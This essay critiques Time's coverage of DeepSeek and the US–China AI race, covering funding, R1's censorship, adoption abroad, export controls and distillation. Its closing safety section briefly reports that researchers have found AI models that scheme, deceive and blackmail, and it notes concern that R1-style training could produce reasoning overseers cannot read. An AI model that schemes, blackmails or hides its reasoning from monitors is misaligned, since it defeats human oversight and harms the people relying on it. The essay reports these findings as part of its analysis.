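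State investors played a larger part in the second round, which went ahead after the summer's pause and raised nearly $16 billion. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reported that the investors included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. Registration records from November show that the investors bought in through a partnership that owns 17.3% of DeepSeek, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, contributed about 7.7% of the round, equivalent to around 1.3% of DeepSeek. Tencent and the battery maker CATL, both private, each contributed more.

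These investments don't make Harris right about January 2025, because they came more than a year later, when DeepSeek needed far more computing power than Liang alone could pay for. Even then, private companies and Liang were the largest known investors.

### R1 and Tiananmen

The Chinese state can influence what a company makes without owning shares in it. When Time's staff asked R1 about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, they got the reply "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope" and a suggestion to discuss something else. The explainer attributed this to China's restrictions on criticism of the Communist Party. Those restrictions apply to both private and state-owned companies, so the refusal is not evidence of who paid for R1.

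Time tested DeepSeek with a single question, and the article doesn't specify whether the staff used DeepSeek's own app or a copy of the model running elsewhere. This matters because a company can block answers on a subject either by training the model to refuse or by adding a filter to the app. A filter would affect only people who use DeepSeek's service. A trained refusal would also be present in the published weights, although other developers could try to train it away.

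Campbell doesn't mention R1's censorship in either the profile or the feature. The feature discusses Chinese regulation at some length, but as a commercial advantage, using robotaxis and flying cars as examples. For readers deciding whether to use a Chinese chatbot, R1's lack of answers about Tiananmen was probably more relevant than information about Liang's village.

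## What DeepSeek meant for American leadership

Censorship has done little to stop foreign companies from using Chinese models, according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026). Foreign use is one of Campbell's main reasons for thinking that China might beat the United States in AI. He came to that view gradually. In his April 2025 profile of Liang, he gave no opinion on who was ahead, but his January 2026 feature was headlined *How China Caught Up on AI—and May Now Win the Future*.

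### From January 2025 to January 2026

A week after R1's release, Time's explainer still put the United States ahead, mainly because American companies had far more computing power. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957, but the explainer ended by suggesting that several countries might come to have powerful AI, with none dominant. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, expected that, barring a war, China would build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, no more than a year after the United States.

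On this subject, Campbell's profile three months later says only that American dominance in technology "was being openly questioned". That was true, but he doesn't say who was questioning it or whether they were right.

Time's December 2025 cover story is more definite but less consistent. In the passage set in Washington, DeepSeek's methods allow China "to erase the gap" with Silicon Valley, but in the passage set in China, the country's leaders concede that the United States still has "a clear lead" in models, advanced chips and private investment. Both could be true if American companies pulled ahead again during the year, but the story doesn't mention this.

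Campbell reused the second passage in the feature but changed how he described the American lead in models, chips and money. In December, he wrote that China's own leaders admitted the lead. In the feature, he calls it "the common perception" and sets that perception against China's engineers, low costs and state-led development. He cites no new model or test that would justify the change.

### How China might win

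Campbell writes that R1's success set off a rush of investment in Chinese AI, with cities and regions competing to back a local champion. He cites Alibaba, which announced plans in February 2025 to spend $53 billion on AI over three years. DeepSeek probably encouraged this spending, but other Chinese labs were doing well before anyone could react to R1. Yasir Atalan noted in CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* that three of them announced models ahead of the Lunar New Year, in late January, and claimed they could match OpenAI's o1. These labs must already have hired their researchers and obtained their chips by then.

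Campbell writes that officials in Washington have compared the pursuit of AGI to the Manhattan Project, while China cares more about diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy. In August 2025 the Chinese government announced its AI+ Initiative, which aims to integrate AI into 90% of the economy by 2030. Tax breaks support the research behind it. A company that spends $1 million developing chips can already deduct $1.2 million from its taxable income, and the draft of the next five-year plan suggests that this could rise to $2 million.

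The 90% target is a weak basis for a forecast. Campbell calls its aims grandiose, but he doesn't explain how anyone would measure it. A factory full of robots might count, and so might a bank that gives its staff a chatbot. He links the target to an article from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, whose web address includes the words "why wont work". The article's author apparently doubted the plan, but Campbell gives no hint of this.

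DeepSeek is also a poor example of Beijing's policy of promoting practical uses of AI. Liang founded it to pursue AGI, a goal that Huw Roberts, in RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, called "the exception rather than the rule" in the Chinese industry. Zhu Song-chun wants AGI too, and the state sponsors his institute. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, constraints on the industry, as well as Beijing's policy, have pushed Chinese developers toward practical uses.

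Low prices are supposed to help Chinese AI spread abroad. MiniMax tries to offer services comparable to OpenAI's at about a tenth of the cost, and its head, Yan Junjie, told Campbell that many people in South and South-East Asia would balk at paying $200 a month for ChatGPT Pro. This comparison exaggerates MiniMax's price advantage, since OpenAI has much cheaper plans and a free version. Campbell's American examples are stronger. In October 2025 Brian Chesky, the head of Airbnb, praised Alibaba's Qwen as "fast and cheap". That month the investor Chamath Palihapitiya said that his firm preferred Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to American models on both price and performance.

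Campbell compares the AI race to the last industrial revolution, after which the United States overtook Britain and Germany. He suggests that "real-world adoption may determine the race" this time as well. China could then win without inventing the best models if its companies undercut Western rivals, especially in robots, vehicles and other machines that run on AI.

Roberts had made much of the same argument a year earlier. He didn't think R1 was a turning point, but he could imagine China pulling ahead as the benefits of practical use accumulated, and Americans realising only slowly that they had chosen the wrong path. He also thought China might succeed with a different kind of AI, inspired by the brain. Campbell covers that possibility through Zhu, whose model TongTong is meant to learn from causes instead of enormous amounts of text. The only evidence that TongTong reasons like a six-year-old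 is Zhu's own statement.

### Adoption at home and abroad

Campbell treats the adoption of AI in China and the adoption of Chinese models abroad as the same thing. Installing robots in a Chinese factory makes China's economy more productive, but when Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen, the productivity gain goes to an American company. Alibaba may gain influence and future customers, though the historical comparison is about countries that put new technology to work at home. In that part of the argument, Airbnb's use of Qwen counts in America's favor.

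The best reply to Campbell's feature comes from Jeffrey Ding, whom it quotes and who wrote a book on how the diffusion of technology shapes competition between great powers. Ding distinguishes between doing well on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, and using the technology to make businesses more productive. He thinks the United States is "very well positioned" for what he calls "a diffusion marathon". Campbell accepts that the United States has so far been much faster than China at spreading general-purpose technologies, those with uses throughout an economy, and that this usually takes several decades. He asks whether AI will be different. If it isn't, history favours the United States, and 2030 will be too early to declare a winner.

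The feature's most useful figures on adoption are for robotaxis. Baidu's Apollo Go provides 250,000 rides a week, about the same as its American competitor Waymo. Each has about 1,000 vehicles in its main city, but Waymo has around a quarter of the ride-hailing market in San Francisco, while Apollo Go has 1% in Wuhan. Campbell takes the 1% as a sign of how much Apollo Go can still grow. That may be right, but when he wrote, Apollo Go had no lead in rides, and Waymo had gone much further in replacing human drivers in its city.

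Campbell also argues that Chinese regulation helps. In the United States, companies may do anything the law doesn't forbid, which he thinks leads to lawsuits once AI products reach the streets. In China they may do only what the rules describe, so the government writes the rules first. His example is XPeng's flying car, which needed new regulations on everything from the number of wheels on its ground vehicle to the pilot's qualifications. XPeng's founder, He Xiaopeng, called the meetings between ministries "very effective". A company with less government support might find it harder to get those meetings.

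Most of the people Campbell quotes on China's prospects have a business interest in what they say. Jensen Huang asks why anyone would underestimate "such an extraordinary country", but Nvidia wants to sell chips there, and a strong Chinese industry helps its case for being allowed to. Yan says that low spending will make MiniMax more sustainable than its American competitors, but MiniMax has less to spend. Robin Li says he doesn't think about AGI much, and Baidu earns its money from applications. Li's remark that China is a few years behind on chips is his most credible, because it goes against his interest. None of them claims that Chinese models are the best. Li says only that China is catching up fast, so the headline's "caught up" goes further than Campbell's interviews.

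### Did R1 show that export controls had failed?

Campbell concedes that China has a "hardware deficit". Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 76% of the processing power of Nvidia's H200 and two-thirds of its memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data. But comparing single chips doesn't show how many Huawei can make.

Three think-tank commentaries from early 2025 argued that American export controls still had some use after R1, but they differed on how much had changed. Atalan was the most critical of the policy. He wrote that R1 had appeared "contrary to what export controls promised" and that such controls "cannot kill innovation", because companies without the best chips find other methods. But he expected the controls to limit how widely China could offer AI services, since a model uses a lot of computing power every time it answers. He recommended narrower rules and better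 enforcement.

Roberts thought it was too early to judge. DeepSeek had obtained its H800s before the United States banned their sale to China in October 2023, so R1 was hardly a test of the stricter rules. He also noted that DeepSeek had published its models, which let Western companies copy its methods and run them on more chips.

In a joint interview, *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money* (Sheehan and Winter-Levy, 2025), Sam Winter-Levy separated two aims of export controls that people often confuse. R1 cast doubt on whether the controls could stop China from training any highly capable model. It did not undermine the more modest aim of slowing the spread of powerful AI through China's economy and military, because serving billions of people takes far more chips than training one impressive model.

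If Winter-Levy is right, a chip shortage is a bigger obstacle to adoption than to invention, which is a problem for Campbell, who presents adoption as the way for China to compete while it lacks GPUs. A training run like V3's is over in two months, but a popular chatbot needs GPUs for as long as it runs. Robots and cars can carry some of their own chips, but their makers still have to obtain them.

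Open weights let Chinese models spread abroad despite the export controls, because their developers don't have to supply the computing power. Airbnb, for example, runs its versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). But this doesn't help users inside China, such as a hospital in Wuhan.

Winter-Levy didn't expect the Trump administration to respond to a Chinese breakthrough by selling China better chips, but eleven months later Trump agreed to the sale of the H200. DeepSeek's more immediate effect in Washington was to strengthen the case for building quickly with less regulation. According to the cover story, the adviser Sriram Krishnan had been making that case for a year and felt "both vindicated and alarmed" by R1.

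### The position in late 2026

American companies have the strongest models in late 2026, and the best Chinese open-weight models trail them by some months. DeepSeek has released V4 since the feature appeared, without taking the lead. The gap could reach nine months, according to the headline of *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). A gap of that size fits Brundage's forecast of less than a year better than the phrase "caught up".

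Campbell's observation that American companies were choosing Chinese models has held up much better. By June 2026 many technology firms were turning to DeepSeek to save money, Hale (2026) reported in *Many US tech firms are turning to China's DeepSeek*. In November an investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China found that Chinese open-weight models were "already widely used across the American economy". Like Campbell, the committees cited low cost, and they added that the models performed nearly as well as the best and were easy to customise. No American open-weight model offered the same combination.

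Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, named the three companies the committees had focused on: Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor. IANS reported that Chinese models help Airbnb with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that one of its Qwen models summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. It also reported that DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Three companies are too few to show how common this is nationally, and the committees admitted that much of the use is hard to track.

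Campbell's argument depends on cheap models winning customers, but Airbnb and DoorDash had used Chinese models without paying the developers anything. Their choice may help Alibaba's reputation, though it doesn't fund the next Qwen. This could change, since the committees believed that Chinese developers had begun trying to make money from their popularity.

The two chairmen, both Republicans, feared that American companies would become dependent on Chinese AI. They compared it to the Huawei and ZTE equipment that American telephone companies bought because it was cheap and that cost billions of dollars to remove. DoorDash estimated that replacing one of its models could take six months, which would be inconvenient but much easier than rebuilding a telephone network. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) announced the findings under a headline accusing China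 of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. In July 2025, Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had used the same word to describe America's plan to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack".

As the committees were warning about Chinese success, Chinese developers faced new obstacles. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for Chinese companies to use large numbers of advanced American chips in data centres outside China. The companies had used such centres so they could use Nvidia's chips without importing them. OpenAI and Anthropic were also getting better at preventing distillation, which means training a model on a more capable model's answers.

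The chip rule and the distillation crackdown are already affecting two of Campbell's six "AI Tigers", according to people familiar with the matter quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Zhipu, now also called Z.AI, missed its November target for GLM-5.5, partly because of the safeguards against distillation, and the chip rule could delay the model until 2027. Moonshot, which usually releases a major model every six months, expects to need a year or longer if it loses all access to overseas computing power. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* described the two measures as a threat to methods Chinese developers had long relied on.

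The forecasts of delays come from anonymous insiders, and Chinese companies have found ways round earlier restrictions. In the same week, Zhipu released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, and said that a new design let it match models about three or four times its size. This fits Atalan's argument that controls can't kill innovation. Still, if the delays happen, they will support Winter-Levy's view that controls can slow China down even when they can't stop it.

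Distillation also weakens a contrast in the feature. Campbell presents China's new position in AI as a break from decades of harvesting American intellectual property. But a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published in AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found increasingly sophisticated ways of training Chinese models on the output of American ones. The House committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress depended on distillation, though they had a political case to make, and nobody has measured how much it has contributed to Chinese models. Campbell doesn't mention the practice, although it could explain some of the low cost he admires.

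### What the feature leaves out about safety

Campbell discusses several dangers that come from people deliberately using Chinese AI. He reports that the United States has sanctioned four companies founded by former Microsoft researchers for their part in surveilling and repressing Muslim minorities in China. He describes the robot dogs and anti-drone lasers at Beijing's military parade in September 2025, and a former Chinese officer tells him that AI "features very prominently" in military strategy. He also discusses a possible invasion of Taiwan.

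Neither of the articles Campbell wrote alone mentions the risk that people could lose control of advanced AI, but the cover story he co-wrote does. It reports that researchers have found AI models that scheme, deceive and blackmail, and it quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who sees "significant risk" in whether people can keep control of future systems. Because Campbell co-wrote that story, he knew of the subject when he wrote the feature.

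Perrigo reported in February 2025 that an early version of R1, which mixed English and Chinese, solved problems less well when researchers made it use only one language. Safety researchers often check a model by reading its written reasoning. DeepSeek's rewards did not depend on whether people could follow that reasoning, so some researchers feared that this kind of training could eventually produce reasoning that nobody could read.

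A close race makes such problems harder to deal with, because a country that stops to check its models may fear being overtaken. Winter-Levy argued in January 2025 that neither country was likely to hold a lasting monopoly on very powerful AI, and that both should prepare for a world in which several powers have dangerous systems. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, published in Time eight months after Campbell's feature, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) accepted that neither country was ready to slow down but thought the two governments still had plenty to discuss.
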